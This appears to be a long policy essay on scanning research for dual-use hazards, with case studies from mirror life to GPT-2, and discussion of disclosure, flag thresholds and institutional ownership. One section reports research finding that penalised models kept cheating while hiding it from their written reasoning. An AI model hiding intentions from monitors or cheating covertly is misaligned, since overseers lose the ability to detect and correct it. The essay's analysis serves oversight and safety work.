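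The Fink list of 2004 included making a pathogen more transmissible, so a general warning about this kind of experiment had existed for seven years. In 2007 the board proposed a system for reviewing such work, but it was still waiting for an official response in late 2011, according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*. The government adopted a similar policy in March 2012. Epstein notes that this policy would have caught the H5N1 research at the proposal stage if it had been adopted in time.

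Both papers appeared in full in 2012, and no known outbreak has come from either virus. Similar disputes have usually ended in publication. In *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*, Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues (2021) list work on four viruses that editors or advisers hesitated over and then favoured publishing. They add that preprints bypass even this late check.

### Mirror life, 2024

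Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands, and life mostly uses only one. Mirror life would be organisms built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. Several of these scientists had done research that could lead towards such organisms.

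Chemists had been making mirror-image molecules for years before the 2024 warning about mirror biology, partly because the molecules may lead to better medicines. *Wired* magazine had written about the danger in 2010, with little visible effect. After the 2024 warning, the scientific community took up the subject internationally, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*.

By late 2026 the response to mirror life was unusually strong for a hazard that doesn't exist yet. The new US policy on high-risk life-science research bars federal funding for it, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu. But no government has passed a law against mirror life, and scientists disagree about a ban. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that preventing it is proving harder than it sounds, because researchers have to decide where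 useful work on mirror molecules should stop. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) describes progress on a possible way to detect mirror organisms.

*A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years. If so, the 2024 warning came 12 to 32 years early. The case is promising, but nobody can judge yet whether the warning was right, because mirror bacteria could still turn out to be harmless or impossible to build.

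### The 2018 report on malicious uses of AI

Machine learning's best-known early warning, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), came from something fairly close to a formal scan. It drew on a two-day workshop held in Oxford a year earlier. Its 26 authors came from universities, companies and campaign groups, and considered what was plausible within about five years. Some of the hazards were already in the literature. In 2016, for example, two security researchers demonstrated software that wrote personalised phishing messages on Twitter.

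The table grades five of the main predictions.

| Prediction in 2018 | Events to 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Fake audio and video of real people, used for fraud and politics | Fraudsters cloned an executive's voice to rob a British energy firm in 2019; a fake Joe Biden telephoned New Hampshire voters in 2024 | True, on time |
| Personalised phishing written by software | Became common after capable chatbots spread in 2023 | True, slightly late |
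| Automated hacking | Anthropic reported in 2025 that a state-backed group had used its Claude model for most of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations | True, late |
| Mass-produced political persuasion | Many campaigns used language models, but those that OpenAI exposed in May 2024 had gained little extra attention from them | Partly true |
| Attacks with autonomous drones | Drones transformed the war in Ukraine, mostly with human pilots; no terrorist swarm is known | Partly true |

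Three of the five predictions came true and two came partly true, which is a good record. But only the one about fake audio and video clearly came true within five years. The predictions were also broad enough that another grader could reasonably be stricter.

Even the most successful prediction, which picked the right technology, was largely wrong about who the victims would be. The report's scenarios for fake video mostly concerned politicians, but in 2019 the security company Deeptrace found that 96% of the fake videos it counted online were pornographic. A panellist who worked with victims of harassment might have caught the mistake. The report also came too late for the celebrities in the fake pornographic videos that anonymous internet users were already posting in late 2017.

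Brundage and colleagues also suggested that researchers in risky areas assess their work before publishing it and consider sharing some results selectively. OpenAI, some of whose staff had helped write the report, tried this a year later.

### GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage in a plausible style. It released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one for fake news, impersonation and spam. The first sign of this research direction had come eight months earlier, when OpenAI published the model's weaker predecessor. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

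Many researchers considered OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 a false alarm. The full model caused no visible wave of disinformation, and critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and of making it harder for academics to check its work. Withholding the model also didn't stop two Brown University graduates from releasing their own version in August 2019, built with roughly $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

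Supporters of the staged release value the precedent more than the forecast. The staged release gave outside groups nine months to study how people might misuse the model and how to detect its output, with fairly few drawbacks. OpenAI then restricted access to GPT-3, its much stronger successor, while it assessed the risks, and set safety standards for applications built on it. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* (Smith and Sandbrink, 2022) cites these measures as a model for sharing risky biological software.

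OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 seems to have been wrong about the danger of the model itself, but broadly right about the research direction. ChatGPT made fluent machine-written text available to almost everyone in November 2022, 45 months after the warning, and fraudsters and propagandists did use such tools. The warning therefore counts as a false alarm if a scanner grades only the model, and as a success if they grade the direction. The damage to OpenAI's credibility is harder to measure, but people who had laughed at the GPT-2 warning may have paid less attention to later ones.

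### Toxic molecules from a drug-discovery model, 2022

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes how a small American company that used machine learning to look for medicines tested whether its model could propose poisons instead. The company ran the test to prepare a talk after a Swiss government laboratory invited it to a conference on how new technology might affect chemical and biological weapons. In under six hours, the model produced 40,000 candidates that it rated as highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons. The researchers didn't make any of them.

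The first sign came in about 2016, when researchers began publishing models that invent molecules, but the warning came more than five years later. The company's scientists had worked in the field for years, yet they admitted that they hadn't thought about misuse until someone outside the company asked.

A formal scan had nearly identified this hazard two years earlier. In May 2020, Kemp and colleagues wrote that machine learning could greatly improve protein design, and that people might misuse protein engineering to make more lethal agents. Proteins are much larger than the molecules in the 2022 study, but a reader of that scan could have asked whether people might misuse drug discovery in the same way.

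It's unclear how much the model would help an attacker. Proposing a molecule is usually much easier than making, storing and delivering it, and existing chemical weapons are already deadly enough for most purposes. Urbina and colleagues suggested controlling access to such models, citing GPT-3 as an example, and setting up a hotline for reporting suspected misuse. No publicly known attack has used a molecule designed by AI.

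### Warnings about unreadable reasoning, 2025

Many recent AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can check this text for signs that a model intends to cheat or deceive. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Security Institute and several other organisations warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al.) that developers might lose this ability in several ways. Training that rewards only correct answers could make the reasoning drift away from ordinary language. Penalising a model for suspicious reasoning could teach it to hide its intentions. Developers might also adopt designs that reason in numbers instead of words.

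The literature already contained signs of all this. In May 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's written explanation can leave out the real reason for its answer. In December 2024, researchers at Meta built a model that reasoned partly without words. In March 2025, researchers at OpenAI reported that when they penalised a model for writing about cheating, it often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it.

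Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure how readable their models' reasoning was and publish the results. In December 2025, OpenAI released a set of 13 such tests. It found that most of the leading models it examined were fairly easy to monitor, and that current amounts of reinforcement learning, the kind of training that caused most concern, hadn't made them noticeably harder to monitor. The result is encouraging, though OpenAI was testing a method it relied on. These measures were also voluntary, and a company that found a cheaper training method that produced unreadable reasoning would have a strong incentive to use it.

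Unlike most of the others, this warning came from people who worked for the companies that could act on it. It also named particular methods to avoid. A developer can decide not to penalise suspicious reasoning much more easily than it can decide not to improve language models.

### Was the transformer a miss?

*Attention Is All You Need*, published in June 2017 by eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models. The paper presented it mainly as a better way to translate between languages and didn't discuss harm. The method matched nothing on a Fink-style list. The first prominent warning about what a transformer could do came 20 months later, when OpenAI announced GPT-2.

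The scaling results of January 2020 are a less clear miss. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a language model's prediction errors fell smoothly as developers made it larger and trained it with more data and computing power. This implied that anyone with enough money could build a more capable model.

Some specialists connected this trend with risk. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI showed that the computing power used in the largest training runs was growing very quickly, and argued that people should prepare for systems far more capable than existing ones. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", which introduced GPT-3 in May 2020, discussed misuse at length. Soon afterwards, several people who had worked on the scaling results left OpenAI to found Anthropic, whose stated purpose was safety. But few people outside the field seem to have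 noticed. CSET's growth forecasts, for example, picked out "text completion" in 2021 but weren't designed to assess its danger.

A scanner with a bottleneck table might have flagged the transformer in 2017. One entry could have been "language models train slowly because they process words one after another", and the transformer paper's abstract described a way around this. But many other papers also offered faster training, and most of them are now largely forgotten. It's also unclear what a scanner could have recommended. Asking Google to withhold a translation method because it might one day lead to a dangerous chatbot would have seemed absurd, and the benefits of publication have been large.

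General research that looks harmless can also turn out to be hazardous in other fields. In 1943, the botany student Arthur Galston published a thesis on chemicals that make plants flower sooner, and military researchers used his findings to develop Agent Orange, the defoliant that damaged people's health in the Vietnam War. Holtcamp thinks a review for dual-use research would probably not have flagged the thesis, because it contained nothing about military tactics.

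### Specialists gave most of the warnings

Specialists close to the work gave nearly all of these warnings. The 2018 report is the main exception, though most participants in its workshop already studied AI or security. Formal scans have succeeded in other fields. Conservation scans, for example, identified microplastics years before they drew public attention. But formal scans weren't the first to warn about mirror life. It isn't among the 20 issues that Kemp and colleagues published in 2020, and the conservation panel listed the effects of mirror biomolecules only in its scan for 2026, after the warning in *Science*.

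Technical knowledge wasn't enough, however. The mousepox team, its reviewers and the drug-discovery company all had it, but they didn't see the full danger until there was a result. An outsider's question helped in the drug-discovery case. Szilard understood fission as well as almost anyone, but he also had no laboratory of his own to defend and had already spent five years imagining the consequences. These cases suggest that a scanner should regularly ask specialists how someone might misuse their work, rather than wait for a warning.

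The warnings that led to effective action also concerned work that only a few groups could do. In 1940, nearly all important American physics papers passed through one journal editor's office, and the war gave everyone a reason to cooperate. A year earlier, one refusal in Paris had defeated the plan. Mirror life still requires rare skills and equipment. GPT-2 required much less, so two recent graduates could copy it within six months.

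### Remembered warnings are a biased sample

None of this gives a reliable estimate of how often specialists catch hazards, because people remember warnings that were dramatic, disputed or correct. If a hundred other physicists had warned about harmless discoveries in 1939, historians would probably still write about Szilard.

Mistaken warnings are occasionally recorded, though routine false alarms are much easier to forget. In 2013, researchers who thought they had found a new kind of botulinum toxin withheld its genetic sequence because no antitoxin seemed to work against it. According to Lewis and colleagues, other laboratories later tested the toxin and contradicted the claims about the antitoxins and about how different the sequence was. Holtcamp describes a review of 734 research registrations at the US National Institutes of Health that initially flagged 1.6% of them, or about 12.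 On closer examination, none of those contained anything that people could readily use to cause public harm.

Unheeded warnings may also be forgotten unless the harm occurs and someone looks for them. The 2010 article on mirror life would be even more obscure if 38 scientists hadn't returned to the subject. Some successes leave no record. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of researchers who got an alarming result, destroyed their virus stocks and never published. If those stories are true, every list of hazards caught early omits the best-handled cases.

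A fairer sample would start with papers rather than warnings. A researcher could choose a few hundred papers at random from a given year, identify which directions later proved hazardous, and search for anyone who had warned about them at the time. But because hazards are so rare, the researcher would probably also need a list of known harms, which has its own biases.

### How much lead time did each warning give?

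Lead time depends heavily on the chosen end point. Szilard's letter came more than six years before the first atomic bomb test, but only 11 weeks before the French published the estimate that set off official research in other countries. The 11-week figure is more useful to anyone trying to keep the secret. The hazardous H5N1 virus and the drug-discovery model's hazardous capability already existed when the warnings came, so there was strictly no lead time, though there was still time to limit their spread.

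The table uses the point when serious harm became possible or widespread, if that point is identifiable. The AI entries are the most debatable, because language models became more capable gradually and no single date marks the start of the harm.

| Case | First sign | Main early warning | Who warned | Harm possible or widespread | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | December 1938 | February 1939, by private letter | Leo Szilard | July 1945, first bomb test | 6 years 5 months |
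| Mousepox | 1996 | January 2001 | The researchers | Unknown | Unknown |
| Transmissible H5N1 | 2011 | September 2011 | The lead researcher | Already possible | None |
| Mirror life | Before 2010 | December 2024 | 38 scientists, some from the field | 2036–2056, if ever | 12–32 years |
| Malicious uses of AI | 2016 | February 2018 | 26 authors, after a workshop | Late 2017 (fake video) to September 2025 (hacking run mostly by AI) | None to 7 years 7 months |
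| GPT-2 | June 2018 | February 2019 | Its developer | November 2022, release of ChatGPT | 3 years 9 months |
| Toxic molecules | 2016 | March 2022 | The model's developers | Design already possible | None |
| Unreadable reasoning | May 2023 | July 2025 | Developers and outside researchers | Not yet clear | Unknown |
| Transformer | June 2017 | February 2019, with GPT-2 | OpenAI | November 2022, release of ChatGPT | 3 years 9 months, out of a possible 5 years 5 months |

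## What should happen after a flag, and can flagging do harm?

The response to a flag should start with a step that takes little effort and become stronger only as the evidence does. A flag is only a judgement that something deserves a closer look, and when hazards are rare, most flags are wrong. Scanners also usually lack the inside knowledge that Leo Szilard had when he responded to the danger of fission by asking other physicists to keep quiet, or that OpenAI had when it released GPT-2 in stages.

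### Six responses, from mildest to strongest

| Response | Evidence it should require | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep watching | A plausible route from the research to serious harm, with a step still missing | The scanner |
| Consult specialists privately | A first reader can't rule the route out | The scanner, with two or three outside experts |
| Hear the authors | The specialists find the route realistic | The scanner, a conference or the authors' institution |
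| Fund defensive work | The harm is likely enough to prepare for, and some defence might work | Funders, governments and companies |
| Delay or stage release | Defenders would make better use of the time than attackers | Authors, their employers, journals and conferences |
| Seek restriction | Strong evidence of severe harm that is hard to reverse, and that milder steps would fail | Governments, and funders for work they pay for |

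Watching a flagged direction counts as a response only if the scanner writes down what would change their mind and when they will look again. Watching will often be enough. In *Information Hazards*, a philosopher's catalogue of the ways true information can do harm, Bostrom (2011) notes that doing nothing is in many cases the best response to such a hazard, because the benefits of information may far outweigh its harms.

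Authors know their method best and may already have made it safer. Before publishing *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), the researchers withheld some operational details, arranged a review and told the Canadian government what they had found. Such care seems unusual, or at least rarely reported. *Recognition Without Mitigation* examined 54 papers on AI cyberattack agents and found that only 15% reported countermeasures against misuse. Of the 31 that acknowledged the danger, 77% described no concrete countermeasure. A scanner who calls a paper's authors may be the first to ask them about misuse. In the sound-location story, one call at month 7 might have persuaded the birdsong group to round its coordinates.

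Defensive work is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to stop what they are doing, and it can still be useful if the scanner has the timing wrong. For example, a funder could have paid for phone software that masks background noise in voice messages.

Delaying a paper is hard because anyone scanning arXiv will usually find it after it is public, and by then, as Musunuri and colleagues point out, nobody can redact it. Unless arXiv starts screening for hazards before posting, requests for delay will mostly apply to later releases, such as the code, the trained model or a follow-up paper.

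Restricting research has a legal precedent in the United States, the Atomic Energy Act. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) discusses a scheme modelled on it, under which government agencies could, within legal limits, classify sensitive AI research, including research done outside government. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a rule that would make high-risk organisations and researchers submit results to an authority before publication, perhaps with automated classifiers to speed up the checks. Those classifiers would raise false alarms, as a scanner's would, but theirs could block harmless papers.

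A scanner needn't always take these steps in order. If specialists find a severe danger in an unpublished paper, it makes sense to ask for a delay that day and look for defences afterwards.

### When does publishing help defenders more than attackers?

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2019) compares how much publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and wouldn't have obtained it anyway. It helps defenders if they can understand the result, find a fix and get that fix to everyone who needs it.

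For software flaws the comparison often favours publication, since a company can write a patch and send it to millions of computers. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that nobody can assume the same of AI research, because many of the weaknesses that AI exploits are social. A cloned voice works because people trust voices they recognise. No patch can fix that, and every bank and family has to learn new habits separately. Shevlane and Dafoe also suggest judging strands of research instead of single papers, which would help with cases like the sound-location story.

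The case for open science draws on decades of experience in computer security. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding how a system works can make an attacker's job harder. But they object to relying on secrecy, because someone else can still find the flaw and other designers can't learn to avoid a mistake they have never heard of. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) quotes the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which reports a general consensus among security specialists that publishing security tools helps defenders more than attackers, many of whom would get the tools anyway. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* acknowledges a political argument as well, that restricting access concentrates power.

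These benefits depend on someone using what is published. In *When Openness Fails*, Paris and Rismani (2025) argue that opening an AI system can fail to deliver the intended benefits, or add new risks, when people ignore the conditions openness needs. Hall and colleagues cite a similar caveat, that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix bugs promptly. With so many papers on arXiv, defenders may never notice the one that matters to them.

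Withholding has its own weakness, which is that it delays only people who have no other route to the same capability. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this for the release of AI models. Suppose a developer gives chosen defenders a head start of *τ* years before public release. Defenders finish deploying their protection at an average rate of *μ* per year, and well-resourced attackers obtain a substitute at a rate of *λ* per year. The chance that the defenders finish before the attackers succeed and before the public release is

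*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)).

If defenders take about five months on average and attackers about 13 (*μ* = 2.5, *λ* = 0.95), a one-year head start works about 70% of the time. If defenders take two years and attackers three months (*μ* = 0.5, *λ* = 4), it works 11% of the time, and a longer head start hardly helps.

The rates are illustrative, and the formula assumes that attackers and defenders progress independently. Each of the model's four release policies, from controlled access to almost unrestricted release, came out best under some assumptions, so Commey doesn't conclude that release is always better. One reason is that withholding can stop most casual attackers, who have no substitute to turn to. In the sound-location story, a secret police force could probably have built the program from the three papers, but a violent former partner had to wait for the free version.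 Withholding the program would have protected people from the former partner but done little to stop the police.

### A list of dangerous directions can itself be dangerous

Bostrom sorts information hazards partly by what the information conveys:

- **Data hazard:** specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- **Idea hazard:** a general idea that a capable person could develop without the details. Simply showing that something is possible can be enough.
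- **Attention hazard:** a pointer to an especially potent idea, even one that is already public.
- **Signalling hazard:** what an action or a choice of topic implies about the person behind it, such as that a researcher is a crank.

His typology also covers examples that people might imitate, vivid wording that stirs up harmful states of mind, and a long list of harms sorted by their effects.

A public list of hazardous directions would mostly be an attention hazard. Even if every paper on it were already on arXiv, an attacker would still have to work out which ones are useful, as the scanner did, and the list would save them that work. Better judgement by the scanner would make the list more useful to attackers. Bostrom makes the same point about defensive planning in general: the more accurately defenders identify their worst weaknesses, the more an enemy can learn from their conclusions.

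Public warnings about a danger have probably drawn a hostile group's interest to it at least once. According to a memo found on an al-Qaeda computer, which the journalist Alan Cullison described in *The Atlantic* in 2004, the group became interested in chemical and biological weapons only after its enemies repeatedly said how easy they were to make. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) adds that al-Qaeda then used published scientific papers to set up a rudimentary anthrax laboratory, though it never used the results in an attack.

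Secrecy can attract attention too, as it did when Georgy Flyorov noticed that foreign journals had stopped printing papers on fission. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire for this reason. He also describes a "norm hazard", the risk that convenient exceptions weaken the habit of telling the truth. A secret list would also be hard for outsiders to correct.

Nobody seems to have measured how much a public list would help attackers. It would probably help them little with directions that newspapers already cover, such as using AI to do AI research. The danger is greatest for obscure methods that take few resources to use and that nobody can yet defend against, so those are the flags to keep private.

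### Open, limited and delayed reporting

| | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Anyone can check the warning or start on a defence | Attackers read it too |
| Limited to vetted recipients | The people who can act get the details | Someone has to choose them, and they may leak |
| Delayed | Outsiders can eventually judge the decision | The defenders left out lose time |

Limited reporting has worked elsewhere. Smith and Sandbrink describe a British database of patient records that screens applicants and reviews their research plans before granting access. They also note that scientists have criticised a similar system for genetic data as needlessly difficult. Judging applicants by their institution's track record can shut out good researchers at little-known universities. Leaks are another problem. An expert consulted by Atanda and colleagues said it is very difficult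 to control information after giving it to a government, even on a "need-to-know" basis.

A scanner can combine open publication, restricted sharing and delayed release. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured sharing general insights widely and keeping detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. A scanner might likewise publish its criteria and the number of flags each quarter, send the sensitive flags to vetted recipients, and release the rest of the record after two years unless there is a reason not to.

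Someone also has to check any decision to withhold research. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a procedure for safety researchers who want to withhold part of their work. A committee that includes an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert has to record who could misuse the material, how much harm they could do, whether redaction would help, how far to restrict access and when to reconsider. A public log names the members and the categories of material withheld. Anyone can appeal to a new committee, and at least half of its members must have had no part in the original decision. This procedure would be slow for hundreds of flags but manageable for the few that lead to a request for secrecy.

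### Two models that only partly fit

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a flaw in software tells the maker privately, waits for a fix and then publishes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, gives makers 90 days to fix them. If the fix is ready in time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install it. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which, within about a week of telling the maker, the team also publicly names the affected product and the date the deadline expires, but gives no details of the flaw.

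The deadline is worth copying because it stops the recipient from suppressing a warning. Much of the rest fits machine learning badly. A research direction has no maker responsible for fixing it, and there may be no fix. The early announcement would also be riskier, because the name of a research direction may give away the whole idea. By contrast, attackers learn little from hearing that a web browser has an unspecified flaw, since all browsers have them.

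The volume of reports is also a problem in software disclosure. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out principles meant to handle the pace and scale at which AI can find flaws. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a security newsletter, one Anthropic programme has found 6,202 serious flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the volume of such reports is overwhelming software maintainers. About 91% of the checked reports were correct. Since even mostly accurate reports can overwhelm their recipients, a hazard scanner's much less accurate warnings could too.

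The framework from Atanda and colleagues, who work at the research institute RAND, starts much earlier. Researchers fill in a short form when they propose a project, which takes under half an hour, and a longer one within eight weeks of starting. They repeat both before publication. They score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, and a grid converts the scores into one of four outcomes:

1. Carry on as normal.
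2. Publish without the hazardous details, such as the method or sensitive data.
3. Share the results only with people who need to know.
4. Don't do the research.

RAND's approach to project review could catch a hazardous machine-learning project before anyone posts a preprint, which a scan of arXiv can't. But RAND designed it for an organisation reviewing its own projects, and the organisation's leaders make the final decision even when they consult independent reviewers. An AI company that used it would be judging work it hoped to profit from. Leaving the method out of a publication may also achieve less in machine learning, where a skilled reader can sometimes rebuild a technique from a description of the idea and doesn't need a laboratory to test it.

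As acknowledged in the framework, the scoring grid also puts a likelihood of 0.01% in the same box as one of 1%, although the expected harm differs a hundredfold. Nearly all of a scanner's flags would fall into that box.

### When is a flag worth acting on?

It is better to do the multiplication. The test for whether a paper is worth an expert's time works for later steps too: escalate when the chance that the flag is right (*p*), times the harm that acting would avert (*H*), exceeds the cost of acting (*C*), or

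*pH* > *C*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a flag has a 0.3% chance of being right, that acting on a true one would avert $50 million of harm, and that an expert review costs $8,000. The expected benefit of the review is 0.003 × $50 million, or $150,000, which is well above its cost. Comparing expected benefit with cost can therefore justify reviewing flags even from a filter whose precision is only 0.3%. If the chance were 0.01%, the expected benefit would be $5,000 and the review wouldn't be worth its cost.

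A review doesn't prevent harm by itself, so the $50 million must refer to the harm that later steps would prevent if the review confirmed the danger. Those steps need their own calculation. If delaying a release would cost $2 million in lost benefits, a 0.3% chance wouldn't justify the delay, because the expected benefit would be only $150,000. If the review raised the chance to 10%, the expected benefit would be $5 million and the delay would be worth it.

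As with the choice of what to read, the rule fails when someone assumes an enormous harm. If acting would avert $10 trillion of damage, an $8,000 review is worthwhile whenever the chance of averting it exceeds about one in 1.25 billion. Nobody can show that any paper's chance is lower than that, so the rule flags every paper. Reviewing all of October's arXiv submissions would cost about $337 million. Estimates of such small probabilities are also little more than guesses, and the same reasoning can support the opposite conclusion, since a delayed paper might have had a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing a catastrophe.

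A fixed budget limits the damage. With $400,000 a month, a scanner can pay for 50 reviews, so they have to rank the flags by *pH*/*C* and start at the top. If everyone assumes the same enormous harm for every direction, *H* no longer affects the order, and the likelier hazards come first. But an enthusiast can still push one favourite direction up the list by assuming an enormous harm for it alone. To guard against this, the scanner could cap *H*, have different people estimate *p* and *H*, and reserve some reviews for smaller but likelier harms. They should also record any good flags that the budget left out, so that funders can see whether 50 reviews are enough.

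### What false alarms cost

A wrong flag can hurt people who did nothing wrong, as well as take up the reviewer's time. Bostrom describes how researchers' reputations can suffer unfairly just because they work on a topic that attracts cranks, and how the most capable people then avoid it. A "hazardous" label could have the same effect. A doctoral student whose first paper gets one might find it hard to shake off, especially if the flag is confidential and they never learn why they weren't invited to something. Flagging research directions instead of people would help, as would giving each flag an expiry date.

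Safety researchers are particularly at risk of being wrongly flagged, since a scanner could easily mistake their published attacks on safeguards for hazardous work. The law already discourages some safety research. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people who study whether AI could help someone make biological or chemical weapons risk accidentally breaking national security laws or treaties. They often test harmless substitute tasks instead, which leaves more uncertainty about the real danger. If a flag brought delays or awkward questions from an employer, more researchers might choose topics less likely to be flagged.

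Some researchers might respond to a flag by continuing their work somewhere less visible. An author who expects trouble at arXiv can put the paper on a personal website, and a company can stop publishing. The hazard would remain, but horizon scanners could no longer see it. There is little evidence on how often this would happen.

Organisations may also have strong reasons to suppress information about risks if they lack protection from legal liability, participants in the *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* workshop warned. A company that ignores a written warning creates evidence for a future lawsuit, so its lawyers might advise it not to ask for warnings.

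False alarms also reduce trust, as OpenAI may have found after GPT-2. If a scanner with a precision of 0.3% sent the authors a letter every time it flagged a paper, over a thousand research groups a month would get a mistaken warning, and researchers would soon stop reading the letters. It would be wiser to contact authors only after specialists have confirmed that the danger is realistic, and to tell them promptly if the concern turns out to be mistaken.

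## Who in machine learning should own this function?

Someone has to decide which flags to pass on, whom to tell and when to admit a mistake. An owner would be a body with the mandate, staff and money to scan for hazardous research directions, and a duty to pass its warnings on. No organisation has announced that it does this for machine learning, although a defence agency could be doing it in secret. Several organisations do parts of the job:

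| Part of the job | Who does it now | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which topics will grow | CSET, with its Map of Science | Whether a topic is dangerous |
| Searching huge numbers of articles for surprises | Dstl, for UK defence | Warnings to researchers |
| Screening preprints for danger | bioRxiv and medRxiv | Nearly all machine learning |
| Reviewing the ethics of papers | NeurIPS and other conferences | Papers that nobody submits to them |
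| Testing trained models | Companies and government institutes | Research that hasn't yet produced a model |
| Summarising evidence of risk | International expert panels | Quick warnings about one direction |
| Alerting a regulator | The EU's scientific panel | Research with no model on the market |

All of these can miss the same hazard. In the sound-location story, the three papers were too few and too recent to form a cluster on CSET's map, their authors might never have submitted them to an AI conference, and government testers would have had no program to examine before month 22.

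A good owner would have access to the research, including unpublished work, and the expertise to understand it. It would be independent of the people it judges, quick enough to leave time to respond, and able to make someone act. It would also have stable funding and enough legitimacy for researchers in Beijing or São Paulo to take its warnings seriously.

### Preprint servers

Only arXiv sees most machine-learning preprints before the public does, so it could act earlier than any other candidate. The preprint servers for biology and medicine show roughly what that would involve. At bioRxiv, staff confirm that a submission is complete and reports research, and software checks for plagiarism. A volunteer scientist then considers whether the manuscript is biology and whether posting it could harm the public. Anything worrying goes to an in-house team, which can consult the server's founders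 or outside advisers. Screening usually takes one or two days, and about 5% of submissions fail for any reason.

In *The Story behind the Science*, Sever (2026) describes how bioRxiv, which he co-founded, handles dangerous work. It would class a paper on creating a pathogen with pandemic potential as "better after peer review", decline to post it, and leave the decision to a journal. During the COVID-19 pandemic, three outside experts agreed to advise on uncertain cases, but few arose.

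Journals may not provide the missing check, though. *Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity* (Morse, 2025) cites a 2011 survey in which only 12 of 155 journals had a written policy on dual-use research. Nobody seems to know whether this has improved.

In 2022, Smith and Sandbrink compared what three servers publicly said about dangerous content with examples of what they had posted:

| Server | Stated policy | Examples |
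|---|---|---|
| medRxiv | Screens for material that could endanger patients or the public, including dual-use research | Declined work on potential pandemic pathogens, but accepted work on the COVID-19 virus during the pandemic |
| bioRxiv | Screens for health and biosecurity risks | Posted several papers on engineering viruses |
| arXiv | Made no mention of dual use, safety or security | Posted at least one paper that bioRxiv had declined over public-health concerns |

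arXiv's moderation policy still mentions none of these. bioRxiv's has gaps too. Sharma and colleagues argue that its rules on dual-use research haven't had a meaningful update since the rise of generative AI, and that proteins designed by AI can fall outside rules written around known pathogens.

Smith and Sandbrink suggest that preprint servers tell each other which papers they have flagged. If one server had concerns about a paper, the others would agree not to post it until it had passed suitable peer review. Only a few large servers would have to join, and Sever says that bioRxiv's founders have often discussed aligning policies with arXiv. The idea would work less well in machine learning, where authors can put a paper on a company blog and the code in a public repository on the same day.

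arXiv could still take on a modest role. It could ask submitters to declare any obvious potential for serious misuse, as Smith and Sandbrink recommend for preprint servers generally, and let software pick out perhaps 20 papers a month for a two-day hold. At a day's work per paper, one full-time specialist could examine them all. In some cases a phone call might persuade the authors to leave out a file.

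arXiv is poorly suited to running the whole scan. It became an independent non-profit only in July 2026, and it receives about 1,400 submissions per month for each of its nearly 30 staff. According to Boboris, arXiv introduced its new limit on submissions partly to gain time to improve its moderation tools. Its moderators also treat submissions as confidential, so arXiv would need new rules before it could show an unposted paper to an outside scanner. And a two-day check of a single paper is unlikely to reveal a danger that also depends on two other papers.

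### Conferences

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has asked authors about harm since 2020, when it required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact. Of more than 9,000 submissions that year, 13 papers with good technical reviews went to ethics reviewers. The programme chairs rejected four on ethical grounds and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes. In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that includes a question about negative social effects.

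These measures usefully make authors think about misuse, but authors can report only the dangers they think of. The scientists who built the drug-discovery model, for example, hadn't thought about misuse until an outsider asked.

The current NeurIPS code of ethics is much broader than biology's lists. The conference asks authors to consider physical harm, security, surveillance, fraud, discrimination and environmental damage, among other things, and refuses research whose main aim is to make weapons more lethal. The code doesn't explicitly mention AI systems escaping their developers' control.

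NeurIPS (2026) asked volunteer ethics reviewers to take up to five papers each, mostly ones that the ordinary reviewers had flagged. The ethics reviewers recommend ways to reduce harm but don't decide whether to reject a paper. The programme committee may do that in the rare case of a gross violation. NeurIPS received more than 21,000 main submissions in 2025. If reviewers flagged 1% of a similar number and each flagged paper got two ethics reviews, the conference would need about 84 volunteers taking five papers each.

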